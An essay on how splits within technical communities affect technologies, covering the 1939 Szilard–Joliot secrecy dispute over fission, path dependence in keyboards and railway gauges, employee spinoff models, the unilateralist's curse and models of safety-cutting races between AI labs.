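# How schisms inside small technical communities have shaped technology

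## What counts as a schism, and what counts as changing a technology's course?

Specialists in a powerful technology sometimes split over whether anyone should build it, in what form, or under whose authority. Nuclear physicists, genetic engineers, cryptographers and programmers have all had such disputes, and people who work on AI safety are in the middle of several now. Whether a split changes the technology itself, or only who gets the credit and the blame, is a causal question.

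Early in 1939, soon after Otto Hahn in Germany found that uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons, the physicist Leo Szilard suspected that the fragments released further neutrons, which could split more nuclei and eventually drive a bomb. He asked colleagues at Columbia University to keep this possibility quiet. Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter there, sent back the answer "Nuts!" When Szilard and Isidor Rabi went to ask why, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent, and Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote when the thing may kill you. Szilard later said that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely prospect, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

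In *Fermi and Szilard*, Nina Byers quotes Szilard's recollection that he and Fermi rarely differed on scientific or technical matters but differed from the start on "principles of action". Schisms grow out of disputes of this kind, but this one did not become one, and the two men spent the following months running experiments together.

### Communities, factions and schisms

A technical community is the group of specialists, often a few dozen to a few thousand, who can do or judge a particular kind of technical work and know each other's work. A faction is an organised side in a dispute, whether or not it has broken away. A schism is a lasting split in which members of one community stop acting together and form rival groups, institutions or versions of the technology. This definition excludes disputes between people who never acted together, and arguments, however bitter, among people who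 still share a laboratory.

Three other kinds of conflict resemble schisms. The first is ordinary scientific disagreement, which evidence can settle. Later in 1939 the physicist George Placzek told Fermi and Szilard that their mixture of uranium and water would absorb too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Calculation and measurement could show whether he was right, but they could not settle whether Fermi and Szilard should publish.

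A priority quarrel is about credit and ownership for something both sides want to exist. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. According to a Brian Potter essay reposted by (Roughly) Daily (2025), Bell's company and Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's invention, fought a legal battle costing millions of dollars until Bell won in 1879. The telephone would have been much the same whoever had won.

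A business rivalry differs from a schism in that the competing firms were never one group. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert describes the contest between Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS video recorders, which ran from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s after the companies failed to agree on a common format. That rivalry decided which machine people owned, so a conflict can be important without being a schism. The distinction can blur when a faction leaves to found a company and then competes with its old colleagues.

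### Direction, pace and control

A technology's trajectory consists of its direction (which designs people pursue), its pace (how fast they pursue them) and its control (who has charge of the result). A conflict can change one of these without changing the others. The telephone lawsuit settled who controlled the technology but did not change its direction. Redirection is a change in which technical option people pursue, and claiming it requires stronger evidence than claiming a delay or a change of owner.

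Four questions help to tell a split that changed a trajectory from one that merely happened alongside it.

1. *Which technical options were open?* No faction can redirect a technology that has only one workable design. An option was open if competent people at the time thought it could work and somebody could have paid for it.
2. *Who had the power to choose?* Sometimes the specialists had it themselves. Otherwise it lay with a gatekeeper, meaning a person or body whose consent they needed, such as a journal editor or regulator, or with an outside sponsor: a state, firm, funder or user base that could give one faction the means to carry on alone.
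3. *Did the split alter that choice?* The best evidence is a decision that moved after the factions parted, taken by people who knew of the quarrel and gave it weight.
4. *What else could explain the outcome?* Cost, war, public demand or a foreign competitor might have produced the same result with the community united.

Asking what else could explain an outcome means building a counterfactual, an account of what would probably have happened without the split. Historical records sometimes allow a fair guess. Railway gauge, which Puffert traces in detail, is a good trial case even though no schism was involved. George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways near Newcastle where he had gained his experience, and he used it on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. A competing team for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, so the choice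 of contractor decided the gauge. Over half the world's railways use Stephenson's gauge today, but technical merit is a poor explanation, since most engineering opinion has favoured a broader one.

### How an early accident can pick the winner

One contract could matter that much because each new line benefited from matching its neighbours. Economists call a process path-dependent when long-past events, some of them accidental, still affect its outcome. Lock-in occurs when one option is so far ahead that newcomers choose it even if they would otherwise have preferred another.

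The economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) begins with an island where cars have just arrived and no driver prefers either side of the road. Once many more drivers use one side than the other, everybody joins them, and a dog running into the road early one morning may determine which side that is.

Puffert gives a numerical version of Arthur's model. Two designs, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them get 10 points from A and 8 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Each design gains one point for every ten people who have already adopted it, because experience improves it or because matching other users is useful. Somebody who prefers B will take A once A leads by more than 20 adopters, since the lead is then worth more than the 2-point preference. After that, everyone takes A and its lead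 keeps growing.

Until then the lead moves up or down at random, with equal probability. From a level start, each design has an even chance of taking the whole market. If the first ten adopters all happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 31 in 42, or about 74 per cent, although neither the designs nor the population has changed.

The winning design may not be the better one, either. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 points at first and B only 4, but B improves three times as fast. Each newcomer sensibly picks A, so B never gets its first user, even though after ninety adoptions it would have been worth 31 points against 19 for A.

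By the same arithmetic, accidents can have only a limited effect. If 55 per cent of adopters prefer A and B has the lucky head start of ten, A still has about an 89 per cent chance of winning, according to the gambler's-ruin formula that *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives for this case. A small push, from luck or a determined faction, matters most when the options are closely matched and few people have committed themselves. A faction that persuades its own side to pause at that stage may change the technology's direction, because the other design keeps gaining users.

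### The quarrel over the keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economist Paul David, gave the example that made these ideas famous. In the late 1860s and early 1870s, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his writing machine to stop the typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington put the result, named QWERTY after its top row, into production. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 such machines. Competitors soon offered typewriters that did not jam and keyboards with more sensible layouts.

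Touch typing then arrived, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's layout from the beginning. David identified three features that favored QWERTY. Typists' training had to match their employers' machines. Every additional QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and every additional machine made the skill more worth learning. Manufacturers could also change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily unlearn a layout, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David thought this was the wrong system, and cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

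Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they described how they failed to find the Navy study comparing the two layouts in major libraries and eventually found a copy with an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts. In the study, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's layout went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while eighteen retrained on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But these gains were not comparable, because the experimenters took the Dvorak group's starting speed from its first test alone and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four. By Liebowitz and Margolis's calculation, the averaging cut the measured QWERTY gain almost in half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading time-and-motion expert at the time and, according to a later investigator,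 ran the experiment himself.

They also objected on theoretical grounds. In Arthur's model, nobody owns the designs or looks ahead. In real markets, the owner of a superior design that starts slowly can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later, so a bad outcome that somebody could profitably fix should not last long.

Puffert, who had once been David's research assistant, accepts much of this but still thinks QWERTY won by historical accident. He argues that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with David's point about typing instruction, and he cites the ergonomist Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. The studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put the gap at 2 to 6 per cent. On either figure, the accident left typists with a somewhat less efficient keyboard, but the gap is too small to justify retraining everybody.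 David himself had warned that one case could not show how common such outcomes are.

A sponsor can also deliberately give a technology the early lead that luck gives it in the model. Puffert reports Robin Cowan's argument that this happened with nuclear power. Cold War governments wanted a quick demonstration of peaceful uses, so they rushed a reactor design from submarines into civilian service. The experience engineers gained with it kept it ahead of designs that might have proved better.

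### The case for inevitability

An old and serious view holds that technologies arrive once their preconditions are in place, and that quarrels among their makers affect only details. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. Given railways and electric motors, they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010). The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, concluded that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. The legal scholar Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which were invented by two or more teams at nearly the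 same time.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, take the argument furthest. They hold that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone decides. Their case rests on more than simultaneous inventions. They argue that societies can do without a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power. But if a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides, as nuclear weapons do, anyone who abstains falls behind those who build it, so somebody will. A faction that refuses to take part only hands the work to other people. Barnett and his co-authors run a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so the conclusion suits them, but that does not make it wrong. They also concede that people can delay a technology, which means people can still affect when it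 arrives and, since somebody has to build it first, who controls it. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, answers that people can also steer the direction of technology by developing some technologies before others.

Lists of famous simultaneous discoveries can't show how common they are, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy looked for fuller counts in *How common is independent discovery?*. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that competitors beat researchers to about 2.5 per cent of their projects. In structural biology, where a central databank records nearly every protein model, independent teams duplicated 2.9 per cent of the models. If there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that somebody else will publish a given idea, there is a better than even chance that nobody else will publish it within twenty years.

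Important ideas attract more people, which makes them more likely to be found. If an idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, a figure Clancy offers as an illustration, the chance that it goes unfound for twenty years falls to 12 per cent. He compares human knowledge to a tree whose trunk is robust but whose branches could have grown in other places. This favours the inevitability view for the kind of technologies that specialists split over, since people can see in advance that those will matter. It gives much less support to the claim that the form of a technology is fixed. Somebody was going to build railways, but Stephenson's gauge was an accident, and other countries have spent large sums dealing with it.

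Clancy also describes a scientific community that did split, during the First World War. The share of citations that scientists gave to work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the titles of papers from the two camps grew less alike with each year of fighting. The titles stopped diverging when journals crossed the borders again, but the topics did not fully converge. A war caused that split, and titles show what scientists study rather than what engineers build. The Cold War kept mathematicians apart for much longer. When it ended, Persi Diaconis of Harvard took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had already done a great deal of work on similar problems.

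## Why do technical disagreements end in splits, and what can a split change?

War and the Iron Curtain separated those scientists, whereas people in a schism choose to part, usually after a period of argument. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, which means leaving an organisation, from voice, which means staying and trying to change what it does. Dissatisfied members tend to leave when leaving is easy and argument has failed. A credible threat to leave can make colleagues listen, but easy exit also removes the critics who would have argued hardest.

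*A General Theory of Employee Entrepreneurship* (Ganco, Kaul and Raffiee, 2018) points to growing evidence that employees take an idea to their employer first and start their own firm when the employer is uninterested. Non-compete clauses can make leaving harder by barring departing staff from working for or founding a rival, but some American states restrict their enforcement. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Thompson and Klepper, 2005) describes a study by Stuart and Sorenson, who found that more biotechnology firms started up near companies that had just been sold or floated on the stock market, but only in states that restrict enforcement of non-competes. Stuart and Sorenson presumed that the founders came from those companies but did not trace them.

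### A model of dissent inside a firm

The same two economists later built a model of how disagreement leads to departure. In Klepper and Thompson (2009), *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, a firm's managers choose a strategy, x, rather as they might set a dial. The best setting is θ, which nobody knows. The firm is worth

v = A − (x − θ)²

where A is its value with the dial set perfectly. A small error costs little and a large one costs a great deal. Events then run in four steps.

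1. Each manager starts with a rough belief about θ and, in every period, receives a signal: a piece of private and imperfect evidence about it.
2. The managers tell one another what they have learned and revise their estimates.
3. The firm adopts a weighted average of those estimates, x = ω₁θ₁ + ω₂θ₂ + … + ωₙθₙ. The weights add up to 1 and measure each manager's influence.
4. Manager i compares the firm's choice with their own estimate. The gap is Δᵢ = θᵢ − x, and the manager believes that the firm is losing Δᵢ² in value. The manager leaves once Δᵢ² ≥ k, where k is the cost of starting a firm.

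The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot go on disagreeing once their conclusions are common knowledge. To explain why disagreements persist, Klepper and Thompson assume that in some firms one manager has better information than the rest, and that the rest cannot tell. The colleagues weigh everyone's evidence equally, while the better-informed manager gives their own evidence more weight, so discussion narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it.

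Suppose this manager thinks the best setting is 10, the colleagues all think it is 4, and the manager's weight in the decision is 0.3. The firm chooses 5.8. The manager perceives a loss of 4.2², or about 18, and stays if starting a new firm would cost 20. Then a new owner cuts the manager's weight to 0.2. The firm's choice moves to 5.2, the perceived loss rises to about 23, and the manager leaves, although nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

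In the model, more precise evidence makes any split happen sooner but doesn't change the chance that one ever happens. It brings the managers' estimates together faster, but it also makes each manager respond more strongly to what they see.

The equations include the cost of starting a firm but not who pays it. In the text, Klepper and Thompson add that a dissenter needs outsiders who can judge the idea better than the firm's managers and who think it worth the money. Founders in cars and semiconductors could rarely pay for their own firms, so they turned to suppliers, customers, relatives and other people in the industry. Semiconductor founders also turned to venture capitalists, many of them industry veterans. These backers are the outside sponsors described in the first section.

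### What happened in cars, chips and lasers

Olds Motor Works made the first great American car, the one-cylinder Curved Dash Runabout. Ransom Olds had given up control to Samuel Smith, a wealthy businessman with little manufacturing experience, to pay for the company's entry into the industry. They clashed over whether to build larger cars and how to reduce defects, and Olds had left by 1904. Two years later the head of sales and the chief engineer proposed a four-cylinder car as a compromise. The Smiths withdrew their support at the last minute, so the two men left and built it elsewhere. Olds Motor Works produced seven spinoffs in all.

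Fairchild Semiconductor, Silicon Valley's first major firm, produced 24 spin-offs. Fairchild itself began with a split in 1957, when eight leading employees left William Shockley's company after a management conflict and a disagreement about silicon transistors. Fairchild went on to co-invent the integrated circuit, but its head of research, Gordon Moore, did not see the invention's full potential, and two groups left in 1961 to pursue integrated circuits. In 1968 Moore and Robert Noyce left to found Intel, partly because Fairchild could not bring new products to market.

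Technical disagreement explains only some splits. Klepper and Thompson list thirteen leading Silicon Valley spinoffs from 1957 to 1986, and name a technical dispute or frustration among the causes of six. The founders of the other seven left over takeovers, new bosses, stock options or personal tensions. Disputes about the product were more prominent in the laser industry. Spectra-Physics, for example, studied a miniature version of its helium-neon laser and decided against it. A research manager who saw more promise in the idea left to found Uniphase, whose work led to hand-held scanners.

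Klepper and Thompson also collect five patterns from studies of whole industries, most of them American.

| Pattern | Exceptions | Explanation in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Spinoffs become more frequent until the parent is about 14 years old, then less frequent | Disk drives, tyres | Disagreement takes time to build up, and later evidence brings estimates together |
| Spinoffs cluster around takeovers and changes of chief executive | In biotechnology and semiconductors, only takeovers by firms from other industries have this effect | New bosses reduce the dissenter's influence |
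| Better firms produce more spinoffs | Lasers, when counted by type of laser | Only firms with an unusually well-informed manager split, and that manager also improves their decisions |
| Better firms produce better spinoffs | Lasers; mixed evidence in disk drives | The same manager helps the parent and then the spinoff |
| Spinoffs do better than other new firms, and at least as well as firms moving in from related industries | None reported | Founders take with them what they learned at the parent |

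The model's fit is less impressive than it looks, because Klepper and Thompson designed it with these patterns in mind. They concede that the success of spinoffs is "virtually built into the model". Their case histories mainly cover firms that succeeded, so they include few dissenters who left to pursue a bad idea. The histories also rely partly on the testimony of founders, who have reason to remember themselves as visionaries.

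Cabral and Wang's *Spin-offs* (2010) explains the early car industry without assuming any disagreement. In their model, employees leave when they discover that they are good entrepreneurs or that their employer has poor prospects, so spinoffs should appear alongside failing parents. Both Olds and Fairchild were in decline when most of their offshoots left. The model does not require founders to have argued for a particular product and lost, but the histories show that they did. A struggling firm probably makes such arguments more likely and easier to abandon.

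### Leaving to keep the old design

Dissenters sometimes leave because their colleagues want to change technologies. *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* (Thompson and Chen, 2011) describes a team of managers who use technology x and are considering a switch to technology y, whose value nobody knows. An employee who comes to believe in y when the firm does not may leave to adopt it. If the firm switches, an employee who thinks this is a mistake may invest their own money to continue with x.

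Xerox abandoned helium-cadmium lasers after an internal dispute, and some of its technical staff left to found Omnichrome and continue making them. A split like this keeps available a technology that a united firm would have dropped, though it may produce nothing new. That can matter later, because in Brian Arthur's model of competing designs, a technology improves only while somebody uses it.

There is a strong case that such departures affect the pace of a technology. Thompson and Klepper report that thirteen car spinoffs introduced most of the major innovations of 1902 to 1925 that did not come from Ford or General Motors. In disk drives, spinoffs pioneered all five size reductions that opened new markets between 1977 and 1997. Clayton Christensen's interviews with executives showed that leading firms had built prototypes of smaller drives but dropped them when their existing customers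 showed little interest. The engineers then left and made the drives themselves. The case for an effect on direction is weaker, because King and Tucci found that more experienced firms were more likely to enter new disk-drive markets at every point in time, so somebody would probably have made the small drives anyway.

### The unilateralist's curse

A faction that leaves also no longer needs its former colleagues' consent. Once several groups can act separately, one of them can do something that all the others oppose. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this happens too often even when everyone means well.

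Take an act that would do more harm than good, such as publishing a dangerous result, and suppose that each of n groups can do it alone. Each group wants only the common good. It estimates the value of the act and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimate equals the true value plus a random error, so a group makes the wrong choice when its error is large enough to make a harmful act look beneficial. Call the probability of that p. A group refrains with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all n groups refrain with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the act happens with probability

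P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each group has a 10 per cent chance of erring (p = 0.1), the risk that at least one errs is 41 per cent with five groups and 88 per cent with twenty. The risk rises even if every group is equally careful, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be further from the truth among twenty groups than among five. If five such groups instead took a majority vote and kept to it, at least three would have to err together for the decision to be wrong, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

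Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Agreements to hold something back are similarly fragile because any one party can defeat them. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, for example, could defeat the physicists' secrecy pact of 1939 by refusing to join it.

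Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups in this position share their evidence, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or demand a higher estimate before acting. In one version of their model, the true value of an act and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one group can act, it should do so on any estimate above zero. If two groups can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.

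#### When judgments are correlated

Independence among specialists is a strong assumption, because they read the same papers and often trained together. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports an average correlation of 0.60 between judges, and cites studies with correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

A simple extension of the formula shows the effect. Suppose that with probability c all the groups share a single judgment, because they rely on the same evidence, and that otherwise they judge independently. Then

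P = cp + (1 − c)[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

If c = 1, the groups behave as one and the risk stays at 10 per cent however many there are. If c = 0.5, the risk is 25 per cent for five groups and 49 per cent for twenty, so it rises above 10 per cent by roughly half as much as it would if the groups were independent.

Correlated errors also make a majority vote less reliable. With c = 0.5, a majority of the five groups errs about 5 per cent of the time, up from under 1 per cent, because the groups now often make the same mistake. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows how large this effect can be, using 14 simulated advisers that are each right 70 per cent of the time. The chance that all 14 are wrong together is about 5 in 100 million if their errors are independent, but about 1.5 per cent if the underlying errors have a correlation of 0.5.

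After a schism the groups are also unlikely to be equally cautious, since people who leave because they think an act is safe are more likely to go ahead with it than those who stay. If one group has a 50 per cent chance of going ahead and four others have 5 per cent each, the chance that at least one does so is 59 per cent. Even if the four were certain not to go ahead, it would still be 50 per cent.

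#### Is more conformity the answer?

Mavericks have also done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the result might well have been worse if earlier generations had deferred to majority opinion. They reply that the successes may be easier to remember than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential, which the curse usefully offset. Their earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that better coordination is undesirable in a group with bad aims, such as a cartel of mafia bosses.

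In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong says he thinks society already controls many of these situations. He gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist should pass it on, he argues, because later testing is meant to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, where nobody has yet built such protections. Schisms over powerful technologies often involve all three.

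### Racing against former colleagues

In the curse, groups act wrongly because they misjudge the danger, but rivalry can also lead them to accept a danger they judge correctly. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a contest to build the first powerful AI, and they note that the same reasoning applies to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

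Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

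If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which has a 1/n chance of happening, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and loss are equal, which gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Teams therefore take less care when there are more of them or when enmity is greater, and more care when μ is larger, because skill then matters more relative to haste.

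Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
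| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk, because teams can see when rushing would help them. A team has a reason to cut corners if it knows that it is weak, or that it is leading with a rival close behind. But if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters enough, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak and hasty team is then less likely to win.

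A schism can make all of these quantities worse. A breakaway group, such as the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic, adds a team to the race. Former colleagues may also be bitter rivals, and they know a lot about each other's abilities.

However, the model leaves out a lot. Teams' capabilities do not change during the race or depend on spending, enmity is the same between every pair of teams, and teams are not restrained by regulators or by repeated dealings with each other. Every team also knows exactly how precautions affect the chance of disaster, whereas real factions often disagree about this.

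Later work supports parts of it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led people to take more risks in a short laboratory race. This result came from exploratory analysis, and the risks were to the player rather than to everybody. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs competing for a commercial prize when a catastrophe at any of them would destroy the stakes of all. Adding labs again makes each one race harder, and a single lab that slows down achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab.

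Gan differs from Armstrong and colleagues on openness. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its findings immediately, each gains its rivals' capabilities, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Armstrong's teams learn only how strong their rivals are. Racing is not inevitable in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), where two rival countries both find it rational to pause when the expected harm from a catastrophe is large enough compared with the prize.

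### More options and less restraint

The formula for the unilateralist's curse applies to good ideas as well as bad ones. If each group has a 10 per cent chance of backing a sound but unfashionable design, a single committee will try it 10 per cent of the time, while at least one of five independent groups will try it 41 per cent of the time. Splits should therefore widen the range of options that people try, including old ones that the majority wants to drop, but they should also make secrecy pacts and moratoriums harder to keep. The balance between these effects depends largely on whether people can undo a mistake. Manufacturers can stop making a bad car after its investors lose their money, but nobody has been able to rid Australia of the rabbits that settlers introduced.

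A split does not guarantee that a faction can build its preferred design or that restraint will end. The faction needs a sponsor to build the design, and may find no users if a rival design is already locked in when it breaks away. Restraint can survive if the factions still need approval from the same gatekeeper, such as a regulator, that can refuse them all.

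## Did the physicists' dispute over secrecy in 1939 and 1940 affect the race for the bomb?

In the spring of 1939 nobody had the authority to stop a nuclear physicist from publishing. By the summer of 1940 American physicists had set up a committee to review papers on uranium before journals printed them. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), traced official uranium research in Britain and Germany to the failure of the 1939 attempt at secrecy. He also suggested that the success of the 1940 attempt might have changed the course of the war, a claim that has held up less well than the first.

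When a uranium nucleus splits, or fissions, it releases about two and a half neutrons on average. A chain reaction continues as long as at least one of these splits another nucleus. This is hard to achieve in natural uranium because only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the form that slow neutrons split easily. Most of the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Fission neutrons are fast, so a reactor needs a moderator, a light material that slows them down without absorbing many. Ordinary water absorbs too many. The practical candidates were heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb.

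### The appeal to Paris

Szilard had wanted a secrecy pact since 1935, when he suggested that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. On 2 February 1939, before anybody had shown that fission releases neutrons, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was one of the few able to test this. He warned of bombs "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", but called the letter only a precaution and promised to cable if his American colleagues decided on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on uranium but not secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

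Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia had by then found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met Fermi in Washington and argued for holding the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but after a long discussion he said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to wait.

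When they learned of the French paper, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, the neutrons released per fission. As he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, he also argued that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans kept withholding their results, because they could read his work while he could not read theirs. The two men left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who took several weeks to make it.

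Szilard and his friends used the time to organise support for a plan to delay publication, which Victor Weisskopf cabled to Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot, on 31 March. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, whose records would protect each author's claim to have been first, but the journals would not print the papers until everybody was sure they could do no harm. Meanwhile laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, but he drafted a letter asking his Copenhagen institute to consult him before publishing.

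Joliot cabled on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Carnegie group's work. Szilard answered that this work was harmless and that the group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish now.

Pegram, who did not know how many laboratories had agreed to the plan, then decided that Columbia should publish too, and the *Physical Review* printed its papers on 15 April. Szilard later learned that a misunderstanding had influenced Pegram. Isidor Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they had spread, but Goldhaber knew because Szilard had told him in confidence.

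### Why Joliot refused

The press report that Joliot cited came from Science Service, an American news agency. On 24 February it had announced that Richard Roberts and his Carnegie colleagues had seen neutrons coming from uranium. Fission fragments emit these neutrons some seconds after fission, in numbers too small to sustain a chain reaction. On 16 March the agency wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's. Weart thinks it very likely that the French saw this second report and concluded that the important facts were already leaking out. The mistake cannot fully explain Joliot's refusal, however, because he still refused after Szilard had explained what Roberts had found.

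On 19 April Joliot wrote to Szilard with what he called his only reasons. He said that other laboratories were working on the question and that journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy might come of it. He accepted the principle of an agreement but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the problem.

Weart drew on the French physicists' later recollections to explain why they rejected the pact to keep results secret. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. He and his colleagues found it hard to believe that everybody would keep to such an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and neither Fermi nor Bohr had written to support it. The French also expected industrial nuclear power long before any bomb, and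 they might struggle to raise money for it if others published first.

The letter and the recollections probably each explain part of Joliot's refusal. He had little reason to mention money or priority to a disappointed colleague, and the recollections come from decades later, when everybody knew what fission had led to. The French had also considered weapons. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) describes a patent on explosive charges that Joliot's team filed in May 1939, which already included the idea of keeping the uranium in separate parts until detonation. Joliot's refusal was enough to end the pact, as in the unilateralist's curse, but he refused partly because he expected other people to break it.

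### What the French paper set off

On 7 April the French team sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, and the journal published it on 22 April. The figure was too high. Szilard, in a *Memorandum* dated the next day, put the number at about two, which made a chain reaction look much less certain. Still, the French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Weart thinks the news may also have encouraged Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

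The first section's four questions have mixed answers for 1939. The physicists were choosing whether to publish, and no reactor design depended on that choice. Several laboratories could each make it for themselves, so any one of them could end the secrecy by publishing. But only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this experiment, so their silence could have kept the number secret for a while. Joliot's refusal also had traceable consequences, since the letters to the German and British governments followed within weeks of his paper.

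War broke out little more than four months after the paper appeared, and physicists in Britain, France and Germany then stopped publishing on fission. A secrecy pact that held until September might have kept the number from the Germans beyond that month, but they could have measured it themselves. The dispute most likely led officials in both Britain and Germany to take an interest in uranium months earlier than they otherwise would have.

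Weart wrote that Szilard's effort to keep the research secret had "failed disastrously", and he said in an interview for the Atomic Heritage Foundation that with the French publication the race for the bomb was basically on. Popp and colleagues, however, conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme, only a study of nuclear power. Its scientists never worked out how a bomb would function, whereas Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did so in Birmingham in a few days in early 1940.

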